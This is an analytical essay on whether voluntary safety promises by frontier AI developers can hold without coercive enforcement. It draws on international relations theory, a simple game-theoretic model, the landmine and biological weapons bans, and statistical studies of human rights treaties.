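# Can safety norms bind frontier AI developers without coercive enforcement?

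## The claim that norms only follow power, and how to test it

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a one-page agreement on AI safety at the White House. Trump took questions that day with the executives standing behind him, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Asked whether the agreement bound anyone, he said it was "morally binding". The agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

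Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Since 2023, they have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders check some of the work and, in a few cases, stop training or deploying a model if the required safeguards are not ready. When they made most of these promises, no authority could compel them to keep their word. At most, such promises create norms, which are shared expectations, written or unwritten, about how members of a group ought to behave. A common view holds that organisations follow such norms only while power backs them or while following them requires no sacrifice. If that is right, the public can infer very little from a developer's promise about how the developer will act in a hard case.

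### The power claim

International relations scholars have debated this question longest, because states make promises to one another with no government above them. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) is one of the best-known statements of the sceptical position. Mearsheimer defines institutions as rules for how states should cooperate and compete. He argues that great powers write these rules out of self-interest, so the rules reflect the distribution of power and have "no independent effect on state behavior". He accepts that states cooperate often, but within limits set by their competition for security, and he thinks institutions matter only at the margins. Pointing to a treaty that states have kept therefore doesn't refute the sceptics, because they expect states to keep many treaties.

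Stephen Krasner's *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) explains why norms survive even though states often break them. For centuries rulers have endorsed the principle that outsiders should stay out of a state's internal affairs, and have violated it whenever it suited them. Krasner traces these violations through minority rights, human rights, loans to governments and the constitutions that strong states wrote for weak ones. Rulers can behave this way because no authority settles disputes between them, some are far stronger than others, and there is usually a second norm to justify breaking the first. Krasner calls this organised hypocrisy, and rulers can go on professing a norm while acting on their interests more or less indefinitely. A norm's long life and the sincerity with which people recite it are therefore weak evidence that it restrains anyone.

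Ruggie (1995) was among the scholars who quickly contested the claim, replying to Mearsheimer in the same journal the following summer. Ruggie granted that the United States pursued its interests after the Second World War, but argued that its policymakers also had institutional aims. These aims were visible in their stance toward the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and realists at home consistently opposed them. This is a good point against the idea that power dictates which rules a strong state will want. It is weaker against the other half of Mearsheimer's position, since a state can build an institution out of conviction and still ignore it when it interferes with what the state wants to do.

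Mearsheimer's realist argument is about states, and it carries over only partly to companies. It rests on five assumptions: states have no authority above them, they can hurt one another, they can never be certain of one another's intentions, they want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to survive. Much of this fits frontier developers fairly well. No developer can see everything that happens inside a rival's laboratory, and each has reason to fear falling behind. But the assumption about authority does not fit, because companies have governments above them. A developer may keep a voluntary promise because it expects a law if it doesn't. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the text of the 2026 accord allows that lawmakers might eventually turn its voluntary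 steps into law.

The strongest version of the power claim about AI is that developers promise only what they already intended to do or what a government could soon make them do. On this view, when keeping a promise goes against their interests and nobody can compel them to keep it, they reinterpret, rewrite or drop it while still praising the principle. This version is a prediction that a counterexample could refute.

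The claim that norms only follow power can be refuted only if "power" keeps a fixed meaning. If its defenders count every kind of pressure as power, no counterexample is possible. Enforcement is coercive here when an authority or a stronger party able to compel imposes a penalty or a prohibition, such as a fine, a ban or the use of force. A social sanction is pressure from people who have no power to compel, but who can criticise, resign, take their business elsewhere or shut the offender out of a group. A company might lose the same revenue when its customers leave in disgust as when a regulator bars its product, but the customers were free to stay, while the regulator left the company no choice. A norm that holds because engineers would quit over a breach therefore counts against the claim, while one that holds because a ministry has a ban drafted and ready does not, even if the ministry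 never uses it.

### Why else a promise might hold

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) assumed, like Mearsheimer, that states are selfish, but reached a different conclusion. It argued that the rich economies could go on cooperating after American dominance faded because institutions make deals easier to reach, supply information about who is keeping them, and make future bargains depend on present conduct. A government may then keep a promise that hurts now because breaking it would hurt more later. *How International Law Works* (2008), by the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, divided the later consequences of breaking a promise into reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Under reciprocity, the other side stops performing its own part. Under retaliation, it goes out of its way to punish the offender. Reputation works through third parties, who come to expect less of the offender and offer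 it worse terms. Neither reciprocity nor reputation requires a stronger party. But Guzman argued in a 2002 article that reputation works best where the stakes are modest and worst in matters such as arms control and military alliances. If the same holds for AI, reputation would give a developer a fair reason to publish a test report on time but a weak reason to give up a lead over its competitors.

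Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), doubted that cheating was the main problem. They argued that states mostly mean to keep the treaties they sign, partly because they negotiated the terms themselves and partly because reopening every decision wastes effort. When states do fall short, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time it takes to change what a large organisation does. Their remedy was management, meaning clearer rules, open reporting, technical help and a forum for settling disputes, because penalties do little for a party that is already trying to comply. The 2026 accord contains this kind of vague wording. Its signatories undertook to run "robust internal controls", and two companies could disagree in good faith about what that requires.

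Both accounts take what the parties want as given. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), argued that norms can change what the parties want, and described a three-stage life cycle through which this happens. During emergence, a few committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others that a familiar practice is wrong, usually from within an organisation that gives them a platform. Most such efforts fail at this stage. If enough governments are persuaded, the norm reaches a tipping point and a norm cascade begins, in which adoption speeds up because others have already adopted. Governments rarely move before the tipping point without pressure from their own citizens, but afterwards they sign up even where there is little pressure at home, because they want other governments to regard them as respectable. In the last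 stage, internalisation, the norm becomes part of law, professional training and routine, until people follow it without deliberating.

Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm at roughly a third of all states, but add that some states count for more than others. A norm about an activity is unlikely to tip while the main practitioners stay out. This unequal weight matters a good deal for frontier AI, where the relevant group is tiny. Two companies make up a third of the six that signed the 2026 accord, but it would be odd to say a cascade had begun if only the two least advanced had adopted a norm.

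A cascade is also weak because actors who adopt a norm to look respectable can often gain respect without changing what they do. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, call this norm signalling, a performance of adherence that brings reputational benefits or a seat in certain discussions. They add that other states often have few tools for punishing a breach. They think a norm spreads more easily if the main actors find it acceptable, somebody can verify who is keeping it, and it can be enforced. The first two conditions are uncontroversial, but the 2026 accord lacks the third. If enforceability does belong on the list and requires coercion, the claim that norms only follow power is right on the most important point, though social sanctions might be enough.

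### Promises that ask for little

The most awkward objection to Chayes and Chayes came from George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states keep most treaties and that enforcement is rare, but denied that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. States may keep most treaties because most are shallow, meaning they require little that states would not have done anyway. A shallow agreement gives states little reason to cheat, so it needs hardly any enforcement. As agreements deepen, states gain more from cheating, and it takes stronger punishment to deter them. If so, a record of high compliance and weak enforcement doesn't show that deep cooperation can work without enforcement.

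Suppose a developer already tests every new model for four weeks and promises to test for at least two. It could keep that promise for years without the promise changing its behavior. There is some reason to suspect the same of the 2026 accord, since Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of its steps in some form or had previously promised to.

Compliance is conduct that matches a norm, whatever the reason. Effect is the difference the norm makes to conduct, compared with what would have happened without it. The developer in the example shows full compliance and no effect. A company can also break a promise and still be affected by it. If it used to test for one week, promises six and manages four, the promise has probably quadrupled its testing. A count of kept and broken promises would rank these two companies in the wrong order if it were used to measure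 effect.

A promise's effect is hard to observe because nobody sees what the company would have done without it. Comparing signers with non-signers runs into the selection problem, because the companies that sign may be cautious ones that already meant to behave that way. Scholars of human rights treaties have built statistical tests to deal with this, but there are too few frontier developers for statistics to help much. The evidence has to come from the details of what each company planned, did and changed.

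Downs and colleagues show that compliance is poor evidence of effect, but not, as readers sometimes assume, that every promise kept without enforcement was shallow. That needs checking case by case. A promise's depth can also change after it is signed. Four weeks of testing is a small burden for a developer whose nearest rival is a year behind and a large one when the rival is about to release, even though the wording of the promise is the same.

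### Two developers and a safety standard

A small model helps show when self-interest alone could sustain a standard that requires some sacrifice. In every period, say with each new generation of models, two developers each choose whether to keep a shared safety standard or break it. If both keep it, each earns 3. If only one breaks it, that developer earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both break it, each earns 1. Taken alone, each period is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer earns more by breaking the standard whatever its rival does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). Two self-interested developers would therefore earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by keeping it.

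Now suppose the situation repeats. Both developers keep the standard until one detects a breach by the other, after which both cut for ever. A developer detects its rival's breach with probability *q*. Relative to the present period, each developer gives the next one a weight of *d*, between 0 and 1, the one after that *d*², and so on.

A developer that cuts today gains 5 − 3 = 2 at once. If its rival notices, it then earns 1 in place of 3 in every later period. The present value of that loss is

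2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + … = 2*d*/(1 − *d*),

and the developer suffers it with probability *q*. Keeping the standard pays as long as the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

2 ≤ *q* × 2*d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*)/2 gives 1 − *d* ≤ *qd*, and therefore

*d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

If the rival sees every breach, *q* is 1 and *d* must be at least 0.5. If it sees only a quarter of them, *d* must be at least 0.8. A developer that plans to keep cutting until someone catches it faces the same thresholds. In every period, each developer could gain 2 by cutting, but the standard can still hold without any authority to enforce it.

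But *d* must also include the chance that the two developers will still be competing in the next period. One may pull so far ahead that the other's response no longer matters, or a government may step in. If patience is 0.95 and the race has a 0.7 chance of continuing for another period, the effective weight on that period is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. Rearranging the condition gives *q* ≥ 1/*d* − 1, or about 0.504, so each developer must expect its rival to catch slightly more than half of all breaches. With a 0.9 chance of continuation, the required share falls to about 17 per cent. With a 0.5 chance, *d* drops to 0.475 and even perfect detection is not enough. Nobody has measured these quantities for the AI industry and the numbers are only illustrations, but the direction seems robust. The closer developers believe they are to a decisive lead, the less the prospect of a rival's response deters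 them from breaching the norm.

The shallow-promise argument follows from the same inequality. If cutting alone pays 3.2 instead of 5, the gain is only 0.2. With *d* at 0.665, detecting about one breach in twenty is then enough to sustain the standard, and an observer would record near-perfect compliance under almost no monitoring. At this value of *d*, the largest loss that a breach can bring, with certain detection, is 2 × 0.665/0.335, or about 3.97. If cutting alone pays 7 in some period, the gain is 4, and the standard fails even though every breach is detected.

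Realists would instead question the model's assumption that each developer cares only about its own earnings, since Mearsheimer's states also care about their position relative to others. Suppose a developer subtracts a quarter of its rival's payoff from its own. Because it now counts part of its rival's loss as a benefit, its gain from cutting alone rises from 2 to 2.75, and its loss from mutual cutting falls from 2 to 1.5 per period. The required detection rate rises from about 50 to about 92 per cent. A developer that cared only about the gap between itself and its rival would always cut, since mutual restraint and mutual cutting both leave the gap at zero, while a single successful breach opens one in its favour.

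The model has other omissions, some of which make it look stronger than it is. Its only punishment is that both developers abandon safety for ever, and the public, whose losses are not included in the payoffs, would bear much of the harm. Some developers have written a milder version of this threat into their own policies as a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without equivalent ones. The threat is also not wholly believable, because both developers would do better to resume cooperating after a breach, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less to fear. The model also leaves out false alarms. If honest failures of the sort that Chayes and Chayes describe look like breaches in 5 per cent of periods, the arrangement will break down after about 20 periods on average, even if nobody cheats. Meeting the condition only makes cooperation possible,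 since two developers who each expect the other to cut safety will both do so at any value of *d*.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. Employees, outside researchers and journalists, as well as rivals, can notice a developer cutting the standard, and some of them can impose social sanctions that the payoffs leave out. A developer that earned 0 where it expected 3 might also infer that something had happened, without catching anyone in the act. Above all, the model keeps the payoffs fixed, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink argue that persuasion can change them. If a developer's staff would be ashamed to cut the standard, doing so was never really worth 5 to that developer.

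### Four questions for any case

The arguments so far imply four questions to ask about any promise or voluntary restraint, whether it comes from a government, a chemical company or an AI developer.

Testing the claim requires asking whether the conduct involved a sacrifice. If it didn't, Downs and colleagues have already explained it. The sacrifice should be measured for the particular party at the particular time, in money, delay, lost position or work given up. It can be near zero for one signatory and heavy for another signatory of the same agreement.

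A company's compliance with a norm, even at a financial cost, does not show that the norm changed its conduct. The company may delay a model because the model does not work, because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, or because its founders would have insisted on the delay even without a promise. Useful evidence of the norm's effect includes a plan that the company changed after making the promise, or a similar company that made no such promise and went ahead.

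If a norm held because a regulator could have imposed a ban, the case supports the claim that norms only follow power, even if compliance was formally voluntary. The other explanations have different practical consequences. Reciprocity and reputation depend on detection, so a norm that rests on them should weaken where nobody can see breaches. A norm that people have internalised should hold up better there. If the breaches were honest failures, clearer rules and technical help should have reduced them without any threats.

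One test is whether the norm lasted when keeping it meant giving up more. In the model, a standard that survives easily when the payoff from cutting alone is 5 fails when the payoff is 7, and an observer who watched only the early periods would have had no warning. Krasner's hypocrites also behave well only as long as it is convenient. A norm that has never been tested this way may be strong, but its record so far is not enough to tell.

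## Landmines and biological weapons: two bans with no enforcer

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins as weapons. Neither treaty created an authority able to punish a government that breaks it, and some members of each badly wanted the banned weapon, so both treaties faced a test that most promises don't. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but a government tempted to use one against a nuclear-armed state or its ally expects retaliation in kind, so its restraint can't show whether a norm works without force behind it.

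### A treaty made without the great powers

In October 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded a campaign for a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. The organisations' staff had seen what mines did to the communities where they worked, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). The law at the time only restricted how armies could lay mines. Governments met in 1995 and 1996 to strengthen it, but they worked by consensus, so any one of them could block a ban. They agreed on little more than tighter restrictions. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the UN and sign it in Ottawa by the end of 1997. The United States joined the talks late, asked for exceptions, above all for the Korean border, and left when the others refused. On 3 December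 1997, 122 countries signed the ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

The political scientist Richard Price, in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), explained how campaigners with no power over governments persuaded so many of them to ban landmines. They spread evidence of the harm to civilians, built networks that reached into foreign ministries, and tied the ban to rules that governments already accepted, such as the duty of soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians. This shifted the burden of proof from critics of what had been seen as an ordinary weapon to the governments that kept it. Some governments still explain their position. In 2024 Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea told the UN General Assembly that they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their security needs.

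Finnemore and Sikkink used the mine ban as an example of a norm cascade. They thought British and French support in mid-1997 may have helped set it off, because both countries made mines. Membership in the treaty reached 166 states in June 2025, which left 31 outside. In the UN General Assembly's yearly vote on the treaty, support rose from 142 states in 1997 to 173 in 2024, when only Russia voted against it.

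Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must destroy their stockpiles within four years of joining and clear their mined land within ten. By late 2025, 94 of them had finished destroying their stockpiles, which totaled more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine had missed their deadlines by more than 15 years. More than 50 states had made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 of them had stopped. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines still listed 12 producers, none of them a treaty member, and thought that only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea were actively making or developing mines. Open trade in antipersonnel mines had almost stopped by the end of the 1990s, though Iran has recently advertised mines for export.

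Casualty figures are a poorer guide to the treaty's effect. The campaign recorded roughly 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 a year by the mid-2010s, but the total was back up to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025. These totals include victims of unexploded shells and of home-made mines laid by rebel groups. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the 2025 total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. That is probably right for Myanmar, where both sides in the civil war lay mines, but it doesn't explain the increase, because Myanmar's casualties fell slightly. Syria's rose from 1,015 to 1,602, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the worldwide rise. Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) cites a co-author of the 2026 figures, who attributed Syria's numbers to people returning home after the war. Syria never joined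 the treaty, so the rise isn't evidence that members violated it.

### Conduct outside the treaty

The boldest claim for the mine ban is that it restrained governments that refused to sign it. Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) argues that a treaty can change what counts as acceptable conduct even for the strong states that reject it. His best example is the United States, which stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and has laid almost none since the Gulf War of 1991.

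American policy nevertheless moved back and forth. Bill Clinton said in 1998 that the country would join the treaty by 2006 if the armed forces could find alternatives to mines, and George W. Bush dropped that aim in 2004. Barack Obama accepted most of the treaty's terms in 2014, except in Korea. Donald Trump cancelled that policy in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in June 2022. Biden's version ruled out helping anyone outside Korea do what the treaty forbids. In November and December 2024, his administration announced that it was sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a treaty member barred from accepting them. Russian infantry were then advancing on foot, and mines are good at slowing such attacks.

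Bower is right that the treaty influenced a state that never signed it. Successive presidents felt obliged to have a landmine policy, and those with more permissive policies had to defend them. But for three decades the United States fought wars in which mines were of little use, and it set aside its restrictions within two and a half years of adopting them, when an ally needed mines.

Other non-members fit the same pattern. Egypt, Israel and Nepal stopped making mines. Singapore's only known manufacturer, Singapore Technologies Engineering, said in 2015 that it had left the business. Norway's state pension fund had refused to invest in the company since 2002 because of its mines. An AI developer might face the same kind of social sanction, though losing one investor may not have been why the company stopped. Russia, however, has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since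 2022, some made as recently as 2021. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the campaign began reporting in 1999. Outside the treaty, the norm seems to have restrained governments that could do without mines but had no visible effect on those fighting wars with them.

### Five departures and a suspension

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They argued that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that his country also planned to leave, though he said it faced no immediate military threat. Less than six months earlier, Finland and the other Nordic countries had urged every state to join.

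A member of the landmine treaty can leave on six months' notice, unless it is at war when the notice runs out. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. No member had left before, according to the demining charity MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Lebanon joined in the meantime, and the treaty had 162 members in November 2026.

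Military leaders in these countries had recently seen no need to leave the treaty. Finland's defence forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. Latvia's commander said in January 2024 that more modern weapons could achieve the same or a greater effect, and Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without withdrawing. The politicians may have wanted mainly to send a signal to Moscow and to their own voters. It is also possible that officers get used to planning without a banned weapon and value it more once they can have it.

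Finland's later conduct supports the second explanation. Its defence forces want to buy a million mines from Finnish manufacturers for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). If Finland had only wanted to send a signal, it could have stopped at the withdrawal. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) links the plan to Russia's military build-up along NATO's northern flank. Poland is making similar preparations, and the two countries' plans together involve millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

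Ukraine could not leave the treaty while it was at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. It argued that it had joined relying on the security assurances of 1994, in which Russia promised not to attack it, and that the invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which international law sometimes accepts as a reason to release a state from a treaty. The campaign's lawyers replied that the treaty applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and is meant specifically for wartime. Switzerland decided in October 2025 to object formally, as Counter-IED Report noted. Ukraine had the weaker legal argument, but nobody could make it comply, and there were growing signs that its forces were already using mines.

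### How a norm decays

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), describe something like a norm cascade in reverse. Decay begins when someone openly breaks or rejects a norm. If nobody punishes the offender, others conclude they can do the same, and violations spread. Panke and Petersohn expect a precise norm to collapse quickly when circumstances change fast, and a vague one to erode slowly in calmer times. Presumably this is because people can stretch a vague rule while still claiming to accept it, but must either follow a precise one or reject it.

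Much of this fits the mine ban. The rule is precise, and the security of Russia's neighbours changed abruptly in 2022. Russia had never accepted the ban and faced no separate penalty for its mines, since the sanctions against it were for the invasion as a whole. All five departing governments gave formal notice within about five months of the ministers' statement. The response was mild. At least 22 members voiced concern, the UN Secretary-General launched a campaign to defend the treaty, and 80,000 people signed a petition. But the International Campaign to Ban Landmines called other members' public reaction "relatively muted", and the five kept their allies, trade and place in NATO.

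On this account, more departures should have followed, but none had by November 2026. The membership figures rule out a sixth withdrawal. It may be too early to expect one, since the last withdrawal took effect only nine months before. But I think the evidence favors another explanation, that unpunished breaches spread only to governments that already have a reason to want the weapon.

Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann add in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020) that a dispute over how a norm applies to a particular case can leave it intact or even strengthen it, because both sides accept the norm. It does more damage to argue over whether the norm deserves obedience at all. Ukraine's suspension looks like the milder kind of dispute, since Ukraine stayed a member and pleaded special circumstances. But the mine ban is largely a refusal to allow for special circumstances. Every government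 that lays mines believes it has a good reason, and an exception for countries facing a dangerous neighbour would cover most of the countries that want mines.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, now nearly every state, promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins for hostile purposes. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into itself.

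Governments accepted such a weak arrangement partly because many of them doubted the military value of biological weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American compliance is therefore a clear example of the selection problem.

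The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it opened for signature, then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed weapons under cover of drug and vaccine research. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and they had no means of checking.

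In April 1979 a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and repeated this when the United States asked for an explanation in 1980. Some Western scientists found the account plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that military work had caused the outbreak, and Meselson was able to take a team to the city that year. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Meselson and colleagues, mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and animals had died farther along the same line. The Soviet breach of the ban had stayed in dispute for 13 years, even though the leak killed dozens of people in a large city.

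Insiders revealed far more than the leak did. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments had the power to punish the breach, but they pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it only in private because they did not want to weaken him.

From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies. The first objection has some force, since equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. But visits would at least have made a programme the size of Biopreparat harder to hide. The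 talks collapsed, and negotiators never revived the text.

No government now says it has biological weapons or defends them, so this norm is stronger than the one against mines, at least in what states say. Yet the US State Department judged in 2024 that Russia and North Korea still had offensive programmes. Russia denies this, and outsiders have no agreed way to settle the matter. This is close to what Krasner called organised hypocrisy.

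### The two bans against the four questions

Most members gave up little by keeping the mine ban. *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, reviewed 26 conflicts and found that mines had rarely decided the outcome. A few states gave up more. Finland, which has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, joined only in 2012 and had destroyed roughly a million mines by the end of 2015. The United States gave up almost nothing under the biological ban, but Soviet leaders evidently thought they would lose a great deal by obeying it.

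Finland also provides the best evidence that the mine ban changed conduct. It destroyed a stockpile that its army had planned to use, and did not replace it for almost four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Demokraatti reports that the army began preparing to buy mines as soon as Finland's withdrawal from the treaty took effect. Fear of Russia explains why Finland wanted mines again, but the timing suggests that the treaty had kept it from buying them sooner. There is no comparable evidence for the biological weapons ban. The United States ended its programme before the convention, and the Soviet Union expanded its own afterwards. Some smaller states may have decided against starting a programme because of the convention, but such decisions leave few traces. The biological convention did force the Soviet Union to hide its weapons, which meant it could not use them as a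 deterrent.

The mine ban was held in place mostly by reputation, and it helped that mines are easy to find. When Thai soldiers stepped on mines near the Cambodian border in July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member of the treaty, of laying them recently. Cambodia said they were old. A British mine expert judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for no more than a few months. Volunteers and researchers with no right to inspect anything have monitored the treaty in this way since 1998. No such group could have monitored Biopreparat, whose work went on inside closed buildings and looked from outside like medicine. Much of what frontier developers promise also concerns work that outsiders can't see, so outsiders would often depend on somebody inside to tell them about it, as they did with Pasechnik.

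How easily outsiders can detect violations affects how a government abandons a norm, as well as whether it does. Both treaties allow members to leave. The Soviet Union could cheat in secret, so it stayed in the biological convention and kept the credit for membership. Finland and its neighbours would have struggled to build and lay millions of mines unnoticed, and they left the landmine treaty openly, observing its rules until their notice expired. Those who make a promise are therefore more likely to withdraw or revise it publicly if outsiders can check whether they keep it, and more likely to break it secretly otherwise.

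Neither ban held reliably once the weapon seemed worth having. The Soviet Union violated the biological ban from the start. The mine ban lasted longer, but five of the members most exposed to Russia later left it, and Ukraine stopped observing it during the war. Most of the 162 remaining members have never faced a similar choice. Norway, which borders Russia, has faced it at least in part, and it stayed in the treaty and joined the governments that criticised the withdrawals. But Norway had less to gain from mines than Finland did, because its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the thinly populated Arctic. It also had more of its reputation invested in the ban, having hosted the negotiations in 1997.

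## Human rights treaties: what the statistics show

Six governments have left the mine ban or suspended it, which is too few for statistical analysis. Human rights treaties offer many more cases. By 2001, 124 states had joined the UN's convention against torture, 147 its covenant on civil and political rights and 191 its convention on the rights of the child. Each treaty has a committee that reads governments' reports and comments on them but cannot fine a government or force it to change its laws. Other governments also have little reason to retaliate, because a state that tortures its own citizens does not usually harm its neighbours. If these treaties reduced repression, neither foreign coercion nor reciprocity would easily explain it.

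### Ratifiers with poor records

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) was one of the first large tests. It used records from 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation, measured by the share of men in parliament. A simple comparison slightly favoured the treaties, since countries that had ratified them generally had better records. But on torture, Hathaway later wrote, ratifiers and non-ratifiers were on average "nearly impossible to distinguish".

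Hathaway then tested whether ratifiers had better records than their level of democracy, economy, wars and previous year's record would predict. Ratification was not reliably associated with better practice for any treaty. Usually there was no detectable difference, and sometimes ratification was associated with worse practice. The worse results depended on how the model was set up. The result for the Genocide Convention was statistically significant only when the model gave each country its own baseline, and the result for the torture convention only when it didn't. Full democracies were a partial exception, since those that ratified had better records than expected on genocide, civil liberties and women in parliament, but worse ones on torture.

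Hathaway's explanation was that a government gets credit for ratifying straight away, while hardly anyone checks what it does afterwards. Some governments may therefore ratify to relieve the pressure for reform. If so, a promise without enforcement could do harm, because it satisfies critics who would otherwise have kept pushing. Hathaway also allowed for other explanations. Governments with worse records may be more inclined to ratify, and observers may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

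Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, used the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International to score 153 states from 1976 to 1999 on a five-point scale of political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They also counted how many of six core UN treaties each state had ratified. After controlling for income, trade, population, democracy and past repression, they found that states that had ratified more treaties were slightly more repressive. Ratifying each of the six treaties was also associated with more repression when tested separately, though the result for the convention on racial discrimination was not statistically significant. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

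In the same models, however, states repressed less when their citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that links to roughly 1,400 more organisations would offset the effect of ratifying all six treaties, and the average state had links to 495. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this the paradox of empty promises, in which a government may ratify a treaty for show and activists can then use it to press for real changes. The statistics are only weak evidence for this. Governments that repress less also make it easier for people to join foreign organisations, which probably explains part of the correlation, and a count of memberships doesn't show whether activists used the treaties.

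Beth Simmons looked for that use more directly in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argued that ratification can put a reform on a government's agenda, give lawyers an argument in court and encourage people to organise around a right their government has acknowledged. People will sue or organise only if they have something to gain and a reasonable chance of getting it. Most people in a settled democracy already have the rights in question, while demanding them in a settled dictatorship is too dangerous. Simmons therefore expected treaties to matter most in countries between these extremes, particularly those moving towards democracy, and this is broadly what she found for abuses including torture.

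Simmons also tried to deal with the selection problem by using factors that should affect whether a country ratifies but not directly affect how it treats its people, such as how many of its neighbours had ratified and how hard its constitution makes ratification. Neighbours' ratifications are a doubtful choice, because democratisation can spread across a region and bring both ratification and better policing. Still, an effect concentrated where people could use the treaty is better evidence than a small average effect everywhere would have been.

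### Stricter monitors

Much of this research uses scores based on the annual reports of Amnesty International and the State Department. Fariss (2014) argued in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that these monitors had changed how they found and interpreted information about abuses. Suppose a country's police tortured 1,000 people in 1980 and monitors documented 100 cases. In 2000 the police tortured 500 people, but better-informed monitors documented 300 cases. The country's score would get worse even though torture had halved. More countries ratified treaties over the same decades, so the treaties could look useless or harmful when they were neither.

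Fariss treated the true level of repression as a hidden quantity that several imperfect indicators reflect. His model let the standard behind the annual reports shift from year to year, but held it fixed for records of particular events such as mass killings, which researchers can correct in hindsight. Over 35 years, the older scores had shown no improvement, but the new ones did. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), he used the new scores to study ratification. Countries that had ratified UN treaties, including the torture convention, now showed more respect for human rights than countries that had not, reversing the earlier result.

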